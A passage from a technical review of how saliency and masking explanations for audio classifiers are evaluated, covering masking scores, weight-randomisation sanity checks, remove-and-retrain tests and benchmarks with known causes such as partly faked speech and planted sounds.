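ROAD gave low scores to all the trivial masks tested. But it can't distinguish a narrow map from a broad one with the same ranking, so a new score, ARCC, combines ROAD with coherency and complexity. On the shapes, ARCC had the highest correlation with the true outlines, and on FunnyBirds it did about as well as ROAD.

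Scores based on a map's ranking can still be misleading. In Poppi and colleagues' results for VGG-16, Fake-CAM scored 35.7 on insertion, where higher is better, and Grad-CAM scored 19.6, even though Fake-CAM's ranking contains almost no information.

### The classifier also responds to the hole

Like occlusion, masking can produce sound unlike the training data, and the classifier may respond to the filler. This is especially likely to affect the kept-part scores, because a mask with an average value of 0.06 leaves a few fragments of sound surrounded by near-silence.

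Softmax makes it hard to tell whether a mask has removed evidence for one class or added evidence for another. Suppose a classifier has three classes, and a clip scores 3 for "dog", 1 for "rain" and 0 for "silence". Its confidence in "dog" is 84 per cent. If a mask removes some background and the gap raises the score for "silence" to 3, the confidence in "dog" falls to 47 per cent, even though the score for "dog" hasn't changed. A masking score would attribute the whole drop to the missing background.

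For zero-shot classifiers, masking scores also depend on which class phrases the researcher chooses. Paissan and colleagues computed confidence from the similarity between a recording and each class phrase. Adding the phrase "silence" to the list could therefore change a method's average drop, even if its masks stayed the same.

Masked regions are usually filled with zeros, although Mishra and colleagues warn that zeros can make quiet regions of a logarithmic spectrogram louder. Noise avoids an abrupt silence, but it resembles real sounds such as rain and static. When Mishra and colleagues extended their comparison of fillers for SLIME to 1,800 music excerpts, the three parts ranked highest with noise were quite often entirely different from the three ranked highest with zeros. A masking score could therefore also depend on which filler it uses.

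ROAD instead estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. Madabushi and colleagues similarly suggest filling the marked cells in sound from neighbouring frequencies. This should work well for a short chirp over steady wind, since the neighbouring cells contain mostly wind. It would work badly for a gap in the middle of a long tone if the estimate used the cells before and after the gap, because that would restore the tone.

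Reconstructed sound can be the most realistic filler, as in Elrashid and colleagues' test on the wood planer. But a classifier with 50 classes has no single normal sound to restore. If one bark were missing from a recording of a barking dog, a general reconstruction network might fill the gap with another bark.

The shape of a masked region can also reveal the class. If a mask removes a bird's call from background noise, it leaves a gap in the shape of the call, which a classifier could recognise. Madabushi and colleagues credit ROAD with reducing this leakage of class information. No filler is right for every classifier, so a ranking of methods is more convincing if it holds with several fillers.

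### A correct map with a low score

Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice*, describe a case where a good explanation should score badly. They added short bursts of Gaussian noise, which sounds like hiss, to recordings of a woman reading aloud, and trained a CNN14 to detect whether a recording contained a burst. They therefore knew that the classifier should be using the burst.

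They explained one recording with GradSHAP, a gradient method, and the map clearly marked the burst of noise. They report that such a map typically gets a poor faithfulness score even though it marks the right place, because the mask leaves some of the noise behind and the classifier still detects it. For instance, if the map had an average value of 0.6 over the burst, masking would make the noise only about 8 decibels quieter.

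Filling in the whole box around the burst would fix this. Speech from a voice generator has no such box, so Gupta and colleagues use phonemes instead. A speech recogniser estimates which phoneme is spoken in each frame, which gives every phoneme a start and an end. Their method sums or averages the heatmap's values within each phoneme, picks the *k* phonemes with the highest scores, and sets the mask to 1 across all frequencies for their full duration and to 0 everywhere else.

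The test used two CNN14 detectors, one for fake speech from Tacotron2 and one for fake speech from FastSpeech2. Both were nearly 100 per cent accurate. The table shows how much each detector's confidence fell when the marked part was removed.

| | Tacotron2 | FastSpeech2 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, original map | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Integrated gradients, whole phonemes | 0.10 | 0.35 |
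| GradSHAP, original map | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| GradSHAP, whole phonemes | 0.052 | 0.396 |
| Plain gradient, whole phonemes | 0.015 | 0.352 |
| Random phonemes | 0.037 | 0.27 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that phonemes make the explanations much more faithful. But random phonemes also far outperform every original map, even though choosing them uses no information about the detector, so most of the improvement comes from deleting whole stretches of sound. Random phonemes are therefore the fair baseline, and the gains over them are smaller. The largest gain for FastSpeech2 is from 0.27 to 0.396, and for Tacotron2 the plain gradient did worse than random phonemes.

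They also chose different settings for the two detectors, using whichever gave more faithful masks for each. For FastSpeech2 they added up the values within each phoneme, which favours long phonemes and so removes more sound. The advantage over random phonemes remained when they accounted for the length of the recording, but this adjustment doesn't correct for the length of the chosen phonemes.

The low scores for Tacotron2 don't prove that the explanations were wrong. Every phoneme in a fake recording is synthetic, so a detector can still have plenty of evidence after several are masked. The remedy, a mask that covers all frequencies, can't show which of them mattered.

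### Checking the published tables

Even the definition of average drop varies between papers. Paissan et al. and Poppi et al. both divide the loss of confidence by the original confidence. The formula in Domeniconi et al. divides it by the confidence after masking, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 counts as 300 per cent instead of 75. The formula is probably a misprint, because ADCC requires an average drop of at most 1, or 100 per cent.

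Mancini and colleagues describe average drop as the loss of confidence when the explanation is removed, but their numbers fit the usual definition, which is the loss when only the explanation is kept. LMAC-TD's in-domain average drop was 2.10 per cent, while its faithfulness score, which does measure removal, was 0.42.

A more serious question is why L-MAC's average drops seem inconsistent with its faithfulness scores. In the white-noise test, the keep-everything mask had a faithfulness score of 0.34. If that score measures the change in confidence, emptying the spectrogram lowers confidence by 34 percentage points on average. SmoothGrad's masks were nearly empty, with an average value of 0.01, and the classifier kept its prediction on only 9 per cent of clips. Their average drop is reported as 26.37 per cent, but it should be at least about 34 per cent, because dividing the loss by a confidence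 below 1 can only make it larger.

The nearly empty masks may have left enough faint sound to preserve some confidence, since faint sound differs from silence on a logarithmic scale. Alternatively, the calculation may have left out the division, so that 26.37 is a loss in percentage points. That would fit the ESC-50 results reasonably well, but it would fit UrbanSound8K less well, where SmoothGrad's average drop on mixtures was 54.65 although emptying the input caused a loss of 0.86. Or the faithfulness score may measure logits, as the paper's text states, in which case the two numbers aren't comparable. None of these possibilities is likely to put Grad-CAM ahead of L-MAC, but the average drops may not be the percentages that the formula defines.

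Grad-CAM's input fidelity of 0.00 on the ESC-50 mixtures, against 0.69 with mel masks, looks like an error. Changing the kind of mask barely affected L-MAC's input fidelity (0.81 and 0.80) or Grad-CAM's average drop (17.62 and 18.85). A score of 0.00 would mean that masking changed the predicted class on every mixture, including the 14 per cent where confidence in the original class rose. The predicted class can't change if confidence in it started above 50 per cent and then rose.

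Other entries in the same row look odd. Sparseness, which measures how concentrated a map is, was 0.91 for Grad-CAM on these mixtures but 0.69 with white noise and 0.66 with speech. So some of the row's values may be wrong, and Mancini and colleagues reprinted them unchanged.

The keep-everything mask also supports the suspicion that the in-domain scores are half their correct size. Its faithfulness score depends only on the classifier and the clips. On UrbanSound8K, the classifier was about equally accurate in-domain (82.8 per cent) and on mixtures (82.6 per cent), but the mask scored 0.42 in-domain and 0.86 on mixtures.

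Comparing numbers between papers is even riskier. For Grad-CAM with VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, Poppi and colleagues report an average drop of 66.4 per cent, while Cai reports 22.7 per cent. That gap is larger than most improvements reported for new methods.

### Asking several classifiers

Madabushi and colleagues designed AGRI-Fidelity to catch explanations that are faithful but mark irrelevant sound, such as fan noise. It combines a masking score, which they call fidelity, with a reliability score.

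To compute reliability, they train four different kinds of classifier on the same task and mark the most important cells for each one. They then count the cells on which at least a share λ of the classifiers agree. To see how much agreement would arise by chance, they slide each classifier's marks along the time axis by a random amount, wrapping them around at the end, and count again. Repeating this *B* times gives a false discovery rate:

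$$\text{FDR}(\lambda) = \frac{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} N_{\text{shifted}}^{(b)}(\lambda) + 1}{N_{\text{observed}}(\lambda) + 1}, \qquad R = \max(0,\; 1 - \text{FDR})$$

Here *N* is the number of cells on which the classifiers agree, and *R* is the reliability.

If all four classifiers mark a fan's hum from start to finish, sliding the marks changes nothing, so the two counts are equal, the false discovery rate is 1, and the reliability is 0. If they all mark a cough that fills a tenth of the clip, the four marks together cover 1 frame in 10 before shifting. After random shifts, the chance that all four cover a given frame is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, so the false discovery rate is about 0.001 and the reliability is almost 1.

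This reverses the ranking of methods on the poultry recordings where every sick bird's clip had added high-frequency noise.

| | Fidelity | Reliability (± standard deviation across clips) |
|---|---|---|
| AudioLIME | 0.92 | 0.40 ± 0.38 |
| LMAC-TD | 0.91 | 0.43 ± 0.40 |
| L2I | 0.56 | 0.35 ± 0.38 |
| CoughLIME | 0.15 | 0.67 ± 0.33 |

CoughLIME moves from last place to first when methods are ranked by reliability. But Madabushi and colleagues explain that it often marked brief events in the sick birds' recordings instead of the added noise, which ran throughout. If the classifier relied on the noise, CoughLIME got the best reliability score by marking the wrong sounds. Reliability therefore shouldn't replace a measure of faithfulness. Because the standard deviations are large, a method's average score is also a poor guide to its score on any one clip.

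The framework is more useful as a warning about the classifiers. Madabushi and colleagues took agreement that looked no better than chance at every level of λ as a sign of a steady shortcut. This rule flagged 81 of the 121 recordings with added noise and 19 of the 139 without it. It would also flag a genuine symptom that lasted for the whole clip, and the researchers acknowledge that a brief artefact, such as a click from a faulty microphone, could pass as reliable.

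## Whether explanations depend on what the classifier learned

Masking scores are computed by changing the sound while keeping the classifier the same. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead kept the input the same and replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers. If a method still produces the same map, the map can't depend on what the network had learned.

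Some explanations are concerning because they look like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a neural network. In one example, a network estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Guided backpropagation drew virtually the same map for the trained network and for a copy with random weights. An audio explanation could mislead similarly by tracing the loudest parts of the spectrogram.

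### Randomising one layer after another

The main version of the test is called cascading randomisation. The researcher first draws a map for an input using the trained network. They then replace only the last layer's weights with random numbers and draw a new map for the same input. Next they randomise the layer before it as well, and continue until no learned weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 stages on Inception v3, an image network, and compared the map from each stage with the original.

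One of their measures of similarity was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps *A* and *B* within a small window that slides across them:

$$\text{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{(2\,m_A m_B + \varepsilon_1)\,(2\,v_{AB} + \varepsilon_2)}{(m_A^2 + m_B^2 + \varepsilon_1)\,(v_A + v_B + \varepsilon_2)}$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the maps' averages in the window, $v_A$ and $v_B$ are their variances, and $v_{AB}$ is the covariance, which is positive when the two maps rise and fall together. The small constants $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1.

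In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training data and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network can only guess on new inputs, so its explanations should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. The Grad-CAM maps did change, becoming more disconnected.

### Two verdicts on Grad-CAM

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed their tests, while guided backpropagation failed. When Paissan and colleagues ran the cascading test on audio to check L-MAC, their trained decoder, they concluded that Grad-CAM failed.

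| | Image study (2018) | L-MAC's audio test (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Inception v3 | CNN14 |
| Ways of comparing maps | by eye, SSIM, rank correlation, similarity of edges | by eye, SSIM |
| Grad-CAM | changed, passed | practically unchanged |
| Compared with | guided backpropagation, which failed | L-MAC, whose masks broke down |

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. In the image study's SSIM plot, Grad-CAM is clustered at the top with guided backpropagation, a method that failed, so both methods' maps stayed about equally similar to the originals. Judged by SSIM alone, Grad-CAM would have done badly in 2018 too, so it must have passed on other evidence, such as how the maps looked.

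Smooth maps can have a high SSIM even when they are unrelated. If two neighbouring cells of a CNN14 map differ by 0.2, the stretched map changes by only about 0.03 across a window five frames wide, so its variance in that window is about 0.0001. The table uses made-up values to compare a pair of unrelated smooth maps with a pair of unrelated detailed masks, with the usual SSIM constants for values between 0 and 1 ($\varepsilon_1$ = 0.0001 and $\varepsilon_2$ = 0.0009).

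| In one window | Averages | Variance of each | Covariance | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two smooth maps | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Two detailed masks | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 |

Randomisation completely replaced the explanation in both rows, but SSIM reflects the change only for the detailed masks. L-MAC's masks are much more detailed than Grad-CAM's maps, so some of the gap between the two methods in the audio test may come from SSIM itself.

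The choice of measure can change the conclusion. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that, after full randomisation, maps from a version of Grad-CAM for image transformers had a cosine similarity of 0.919 with the originals, which suggests little had changed. But the rank correlation was 0.028, so the order of the regions was almost unrelated to the original order. The experiment used only 28 images. SSIM doesn't always give Grad-CAM a poor result. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) used it on skin-image classifiers and found that the maps did depend on the weights.

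### Why the maps may really have stayed the same

The measure can't be the whole explanation, because Paissan and colleagues also published a clip for which the Grad-CAM maps look much the same at every stage. One possible cause is the sound's energy. Suppose two channels both respond to a loud event in the first frame, with activations (3, 1) and (6, 2). Any weighted sum of them, whether the weights are trained or random, is a multiple of (3, 1). If the multiple is positive, rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 gives the original map. If it is negative, Grad-CAM sets both values to zero and the map is blank. Keeping the negative values would at least show that the evidence had changed sign.

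Real feature maps are less alike than these, but Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that large activations tend to dominate under random weights too. Take a group of $n_L$ large activations and a group of $n_S$ small ones, where every large activation is at least *K* times every small one. Draw the weights from a normal distribution with mean zero. When the large group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the small group's contribution equals or exceeds it is at most

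$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

For groups of equal size, this is about 10 per cent when *K* is 3 and 3 per cent when *K* is 10. The theorem concerns a single unit, but Binder and colleagues saw the same tendency in whole networks. When they randomised the upper layers of VGG-16, uniform areas such as grass and a lake's surface remained unimportant in the explanations.

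Convolutional layers with random weights also respond to the structure of their input. Adebayo and colleagues showed that some explanations of a network with a single random filter look like edge maps. On a spectrogram, a random filter would probably respond more to a bark than to a steady, quiet background, so the map could still mark the bark after everything the network had learned about dogs was erased. This fits Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theorem that an untrained network's Grad-CAM map is positive on average wherever the image isn't black.

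The layer that Grad-CAM uses also matters. Randomising the layers above it changes the channel weights but not the feature maps, so if the maps come from an early block, most of the cascade can't affect them. *Poly-CAM* (2022), which proposes finer activation maps for images, reports a similar pattern on VGG-16. Its maps stopped being specific to a class soon after the first classifier layer was randomised, but other features faded only as the randomisation went deeper.

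CNN14's coarse grid also limits how much the map can change. With Kong and colleagues' settings, its last feature maps have about 15 by 2 cells for a five-second clip, compared with 8 by 8 for Inception v3. Researchers could test these explanations by keeping negative values and comparing the cells' ranks before stretching the map. They could also check whether the spectrogram's energy alone predicts the map.

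### Why L-MAC's masks broke down

L-MAC's decoder was trained to produce masks from the trained classifier's feature maps. Randomizing the classifier's weights gives feature maps unlike those the decoder was trained on, so its output should degrade whether or not the original mask was faithful. For example, a decoder that had learned to extract the loudest sound from the feature maps, regardless of the classifier's decision, would probably also pass this randomization test.

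The first stage of the cascade, which randomises only the layer that computes the class scores, is a problem for L-MAC. The decoder doesn't receive those scores, so the mask can't change. The classifier might now label a bark "rain", but L-MAC would return the same explanation it gave for "dog". Grad-CAM's channel weights do depend on the randomised layer.

Paissan and colleagues report that the similarity of L-MAC's masks drops quickly from the "5'th deepest block". CNN14 has six convolutional blocks, and the cascade randomises them starting from the output. If they counted from the input, the drop began at the second block they randomised, which would be a good result. If they counted from the output, the masks stayed similar through the randomisation of all four blocks whose feature maps the decoder receives. Their description of a quick drop fits the first reading better.

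Haunschmid and colleagues tried the test on audioLIME, a method that removes parts of the sound. They applied it to ten untrained networks that were supposed to distinguish guitar from piano. Any single explanation could still look reasonable, because audioLIME always gives every instrument some weight. Across many songs, though, the results varied randomly, as they should when the networks have learned nothing. AudioLIME calculates its weights from the classifier's outputs, so a failure would have been surprising.

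### What passing the test is worth

Binder and colleagues point out that an explanation made of random noise would pass easily, because two independent noise maps have no covariance and therefore a very low SSIM. Gradients in deep networks can be similarly noisy, so a method can look more sensitive to the weights because it is less informative.

They compared the randomisation test with a test that replaces the marked parts of an image with blurred copies, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided backpropagation did worse than three gradient methods in the randomisation test, but substantially better in the blurring test. The blurring test is also flawed, since partly blurred photographs are unusual, but it tests the trained classifier rather than a half-random network that nobody would use.

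A faithful explanation may also need to stay partly the same when a layer is randomised. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong. They recommend using the randomisation test only to detect whether an explanation changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass. On that advice, the size of L-MAC's drop shouldn't be treated as a measure of its faithfulness, but a map that didn't change at any stage would still be a serious failure.

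The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation passed the sanity check because it produced clearly different maps for trained and random networks. An audio version could use mixtures of a bark and a siren, with one classifier trained to name the animal and another to name the vehicle. If the maps highlighted both sounds for both classifiers, they would probably reflect the sound's energy.

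*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) describes two alternatives for images. One measures how much the complexity of a map increases after full randomisation:

$$\frac{\text{complexity after} - \text{complexity before}}{\text{complexity before}}$$

This alternative avoids SSIM, but it calculates complexity from a histogram of the map's values, which ignores their positions. If the bright patch moved from the bark to the traffic and kept its shape, the score would be zero. The other alternative compares the maps for two classes on the same input and needs no random weights. It would be easy to use on audio, but two similar maps may be correct when the classes share evidence.

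An explanation can also change when it arguably shouldn't. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski, 2026) found that explanations of fake-audio detectors can change substantially while the predicted label stays the same.

### Deleting the marked sound and training again

A classifier may fail on a masked input only because the input looks strange. To solve this problem, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the remove-and-retrain test, which changes both the data and the classifier. The test uses each explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the method found the informative pixels, accuracy should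 fall faster than it does after random deletion.

With 90 per cent of pixels deleted at random, the original ImageNet network had an accuracy of 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on such images reached 63.5 per cent, compared with 76.7 per cent for intact images. The original network therefore failed mostly because the images were unlike those it was trained on.

Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with 16 measurements per example, only four of them informative, and ranked the 12 useless ones as most important. Deleting the useless measurements without retraining quickly reduced accuracy, which made this worst possible ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. On real photographs, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random deletion. They did not test Grad-CAM.

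When Paissan and colleagues ran this test, L-MAC beat random deletion on average over three runs. But if a clip contains one bark over faint noise, deleting half the cells at random leaves much of the bark, while deleting the loudest half probably removes it. A rule that marked the loudest cells could therefore beat random deletion without using the classifier. Hooker and colleagues included an edge detector as a comparison for this reason, and a loudness map would serve the same purpose for audio.

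Even with a better comparison, the test measures what the recordings contain more than how the original classifier used them. Suppose the poultry recordings contain two signs of a sick flock, a fan's hum and laboured breathing, and the classifier relies only on the hum. A faithful explanation marks the hum, but after the researchers delete it, the new classifier can learn to use the breathing instead, and accuracy barely falls. An unfaithful explanation that marks only the breathing gets the same result, because the new classifier can learn to use the hum. An explanation that marks both scores best, although the original classifier used only one of them.

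Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the one they explained, and that redundant information in the input can make a good explanation look bad. They recommend repeating the test with different shares of the input deleted, since accuracy should drop sharply once all the redundant parts are gone. They argue that when accuracy does fall, the deleted parts were very likely informative to the original network. This argument is reasonable for a whole dataset, but it doesn't show what drove the decision on one recording. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) likewise notes that the test concerns a model's accuracy, not individual predictions.

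The new classifier can also learn to recognise the shapes of the deleted regions, which would keep accuracy high even though the informative sound is gone. That would have made L-MAC look worse, so it can't explain why L-MAC beat random deletion. But it could distort a comparison between L-MAC's detailed masks and Grad-CAM's broad patches. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking methods by this test alone and recommends also reporting how much each map varies between neighbouring points.

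## Whether explanations find a known cause, and whether listeners gain

Randomisation can show that an explanation depends on the classifier, but not that it marks the right sound. Testing that requires recordings for which researchers know at least part of the right answer. Sometimes they know where an event occurs, such as a fake word spliced into a genuine sentence. Less often they know what the classifier used, because they trained it to depend on a particular sound. Tests with listeners mainly measure plausibility instead.

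### Partly faked speech

*What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?* (Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compares four explanation methods on a detector that takes the raw waveform, so the heatmaps have a time axis but no frequency axis. The detector feeds the output of wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech network, to a smaller classifier, AASIST. The detector's equal error rate was 0.2 per cent on ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of genuine and fake speech, and 10.8 per cent on In-the-Wild, a more realistic collection.

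One method, Grad-CAM, was applied to wav2vec 2.0's last convolutional layer, which comes before the transformer layers that mix information between frames. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP estimate a Shapley value for each time step by comparing the recording with reference inputs. The references were 20 genuine recordings for DeepSHAP and silence for GradientSHAP.

The fourth method, Gradient Average Transformer Relevancy (GATR), is their own and follows the mixing. In each transformer layer, a grid of attention weights *A* determines how much each frame takes from every other frame. GATR multiplies each weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to it, sets negative products to zero, and averages over the layer's parallel attention grids to get $\bar{A}$. It then updates a table *R*, which starts with each frame depending only on itself:

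$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}\,R$$

After the last layer, each row of *R* estimates how much each input frame contributed to one output frame. GATR averages the rows, giving more weight to those with larger gradients in the last layer, and stretches the result to the length of the waveform.

In the removal tests, Grinberg and colleagues replaced between 10 and 90 per cent of each recording with noise and measured the detector's equal error rate. If a map is good, replacing the time steps it ranks highest should cause many errors, and replacing those it ranks lowest should cause few. They summarised each test by the area under the error-rate curve.

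They then used PartialSpoof, a set of recordings that each mix genuine and fake speech. *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio* (2021) describes how randomly chosen speech segments were replaced to make them. The known positions of the fake segments serve as a coarse ground truth. One measure is the share of the map's total value that falls on fake speech. The other is the share of the map's N top-ranked time steps that are fake, where N is the number of fake time steps.

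| | Highest-ranked replaced, ASVspoof / In-the-Wild (higher is better) | Lowest-ranked replaced, ASVspoof / In-the-Wild (lower is better) | Share of map's value on fake speech | Share of top-ranked steps on fake speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 9.9 / 32.8 | 7.1 / 26.5 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| GradientSHAP | 24.2 / 42.4 | 6.7 / 18.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| DeepSHAP | 15.4 / 39.8 | 10.6 / 23.3 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
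| GATR | 14.6 / 25.8 | 2.2 / 12.7 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

When Grinberg and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked steps, GradientSHAP came first on both datasets, and GATR came first when they replaced the lowest-ranked ones. On the partly faked speech, GradientSHAP came last when they scored the maps by total value and by ranking. DeepSHAP came first by total value and GATR by ranking. They chose GATR because it came first on most of their measures, which also included the masking scores.

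The removal tests may partly reflect how finely each method divides the recording. The two SHAP methods give every sample of the waveform its own value, so their highest-ranked samples can be scattered throughout the recording, and replacing even a tenth of the samples could damage all of the speech. GATR and Grad-CAM use one value for about 20 milliseconds of audio, so the noise comes in longer blocks with intact speech between them. Subtracting the second test's result from the first, much as ROAD does, should cancel some of this damage. GradientSHAP then leads on both datasets, with 17.5 against GATR's 12.3 on ASVspoof, and Grad-CAM is last on both, so the conflict with the results on partly faked speech remains.

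But the partly faked speech barely separates the methods either. Grinberg and colleagues also computed a relative contribution for each kind of segment:

$$\text{RCQ}_c = 100 \times \frac{S_c - S}{S}$$

Here $S_c$ is the map's average value on segments of kind *c*, and *S* is its average overall. With only two kinds of segment, the two contributions must sum to zero when weighted by duration. After rescaling, three of the methods have published values of 1.00 for fake speech and about −0.70 for genuine speech, while GradientSHAP has the same values with the signs reversed, so fake speech makes up 0.70/1.70, or about 41 per cent, of the audio.

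A map with the same value everywhere would put about 41 per cent of its total on fake speech, and the four methods put 40 to 45 per cent there. Grinberg and colleagues conclude that every method except GradientSHAP gives high importance to the fake parts, but the rescaled contributions only show which kind of segment each method gave more importance to, not how much more. Only GATR's 51 per cent on the ranking measure is clearly above 41 per cent.

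The methods also differed on which parts of ordinary recordings mattered. Across the ASVspoof recordings, Grad-CAM gave more importance to speech, while DeepSHAP gave more to the gaps between speech. GATR's own rankings changed with the dataset. For fake recordings, it ranked quiet speech as the most important category on ASVspoof but the least important on In-the-Wild, where loud speech ranked first. A conclusion about what a detector uses, such as Taylor and colleagues' finding on phonemes, may therefore not hold for another set of recordings.

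### Where the fake lies and where the detector looked

The position of the fake speech shows where a detector should find its evidence, but the detector may rely on something else. Splicing leaves a join on each side of the fake segment, and a detector can learn to recognise these joins. *WeDefense* (2026), which describes a toolkit for detecting fake audio, repeated an earlier Grad-CAM analysis of partly faked speech and found that the joins consistently had the highest relative contribution. If that detector relies on joins, a faithful map should be bright briefly around each one and may be dark over most of the fake speech, so the map could score badly on Grinberg and colleagues' measures.

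Their own detector was less likely to learn to detect joins of this kind, because the fake recordings in ASVspoof 2019 are fake throughout. Its equal error rate rose to 6.6 per cent on the spliced recordings in PartialSpoof, but the test can't show whether it used the joins when it classified a recording correctly.

*Localizing Speech Deepfakes Beyond Transitions via Segment-Aware Learning* (2026) compares two detectors that seem to differ in this respect. On one recording, the Grad-CAM map for a conventional detector concentrated on the boundary, while the map for a detector trained to use the whole fake segment stayed bright inside it. If both maps are faithful, scoring them against the fake segment would give the first map a low score because of a fault in the detector. Smoothing the boundaries and running each detector again would test whether the maps are right.

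### Two speakers in one clip

Xu and colleagues ran into a similar conflict in June 2026 when they compared Grad-CAM with LayerCAM, which weights each location separately, on a network that recognises speakers. They drew maps from each of the network's four stages and masked up to half of each spectrogram, starting with the highest-ranked cells. After rescaling the maps, they left cells with values below 0.2 unmasked, because the order of nearly blank cells is close to random. If $a_j$ is the network's accuracy after masking the share $r_j$ of the spectrogram, the score for a map is

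$$\sum_j \frac{a_j - a_{j+1}}{r_j}$$

Dividing by $r_j$ gives higher scores to maps that cause an early drop. A fall of 10 percentage points between masks of 2 and 4 per cent adds 0.10/0.02 = 5 to the score, while the same fall between 40 and 50 per cent adds only 0.25. But the smallest mask was 2 per cent, and the formula doesn't count any drop before that. A map that ruined recognition with its first 2 per cent would therefore score close to zero.

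LayerCAM led at the first three stages and Grad-CAM at the last. Grad-CAM's lead was only 0.6, smaller than LayerCAM's 1.4 at the third stage, where Xu and colleagues judged the methods broadly comparable. Grad-CAM's accuracy curve also fell below LayerCAM's at the last stage, which gives its lead some independent support.

They also joined one second of one speaker's audio to one second of another's and used each method to explain both identities in turn. A good map should shift to the half spoken by the person whose identity is being explained.

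| | Removal score | Share of map on first speaker, when explaining the first | Share of map on second speaker, when explaining the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM, first stage | 15.50 | 52% | 54% |
| Grad-CAM, first stage | 10.14 | 50% | 47% |
| LayerCAM, last stage | 9.52 | 58% | 52% |
| Grad-CAM, last stage | 10.12 | 76% | 80% |

The map with the best removal score hardly distinguished the speakers, while the map that most clearly found the right speaker scored much lower. Xu and colleagues attribute this mismatch to their removal test. Maps from early stages follow the fine detail of the speech, while maps from the last stage are coarse and include silence, so a last-stage mask of the same size removes less speech.

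This comparison rests on one clip, and *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* found the opposite in 2022: only LayerCAM could locate the target speaker. That study took its maps from the last stage of a similar network, but it used Grad-CAM++ instead of Grad-CAM. On ordinary recordings, its Grad-CAM++ maps marked nearly all the speech as important, which would make it hard to single out one speaker. The two studies therefore don't settle which method is better at locating a target speaker.

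### Planting a sound that the classifier needs

To know what a classifier used, researchers can plant a sound in the training recordings of one class only. They should then check that the classifier depends on it by removing the sound from each test recording and measuring how much the prediction changes. If the prediction collapses, a faithful explanation of the original recording must mark the planted sound. To catch methods that mark anything loud or unusual, researchers can also explain a second classifier, trained without the planted sound, on the same recordings.

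Haunschmid and colleagues' networks, which learned to predict drums when a guitar was present, are an early case of this design. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) applied it to recordings of actors speaking with four emotions, adding a cough at a random position to every "happy" one. The network trained on these recordings learned to use the coughs, as shown by its AUC of 0.943 for recognising "happy" on test recordings prepared in the same way, against 0.761 for a network trained and tested on the original recordings.

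Their explanation method resembles SLIME on 100-millisecond segments, but it fits a random forest instead of a linear model, so it can represent interactions between segments. It ranked segments containing the cough above the others with an average AUC of 0.92, where random ranking would give 0.5.

For one clip, they also explained the network trained without coughs. The explanation marked the word "great" as most important, but it gave the cough some importance too, perhaps because the network had rarely encountered one. An explanation method can therefore get some credit for marking the cough even when the network never learned to associate it with happiness. They had the original version of every recording, so they could have measured how much each prediction depended on its cough, but they report only the effect on the whole test set. They did not test activation maps.

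The same study shows that a method can do well on removal scores but poorly at locating a known cause. The network had to count the kick drums in sequences of drum hits. A SHAP method scored best of the methods compared when the top-ranked segments were masked, but it was the worst at ranking the kicks above the other hits. The study also tested shorter labels, since a drum hit fades quickly and its tail may not matter. Labeling only the first quarter-second of each kick brought the highest AUC close to 1 and left the ranking of methods unchanged.

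In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (September 2026) used sounds that occur together naturally instead of planted ones. For "applause", they trained one classifier on clips that also contained laughter and another on clips without it. They did the same for dogs with clocks, birds with wind, cars with male speech, and liquids with female speech. They then took the classifiers trained on paired sounds and tested each one on clips with and without the accompanying sound.

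| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | Concept that exposed the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | none |

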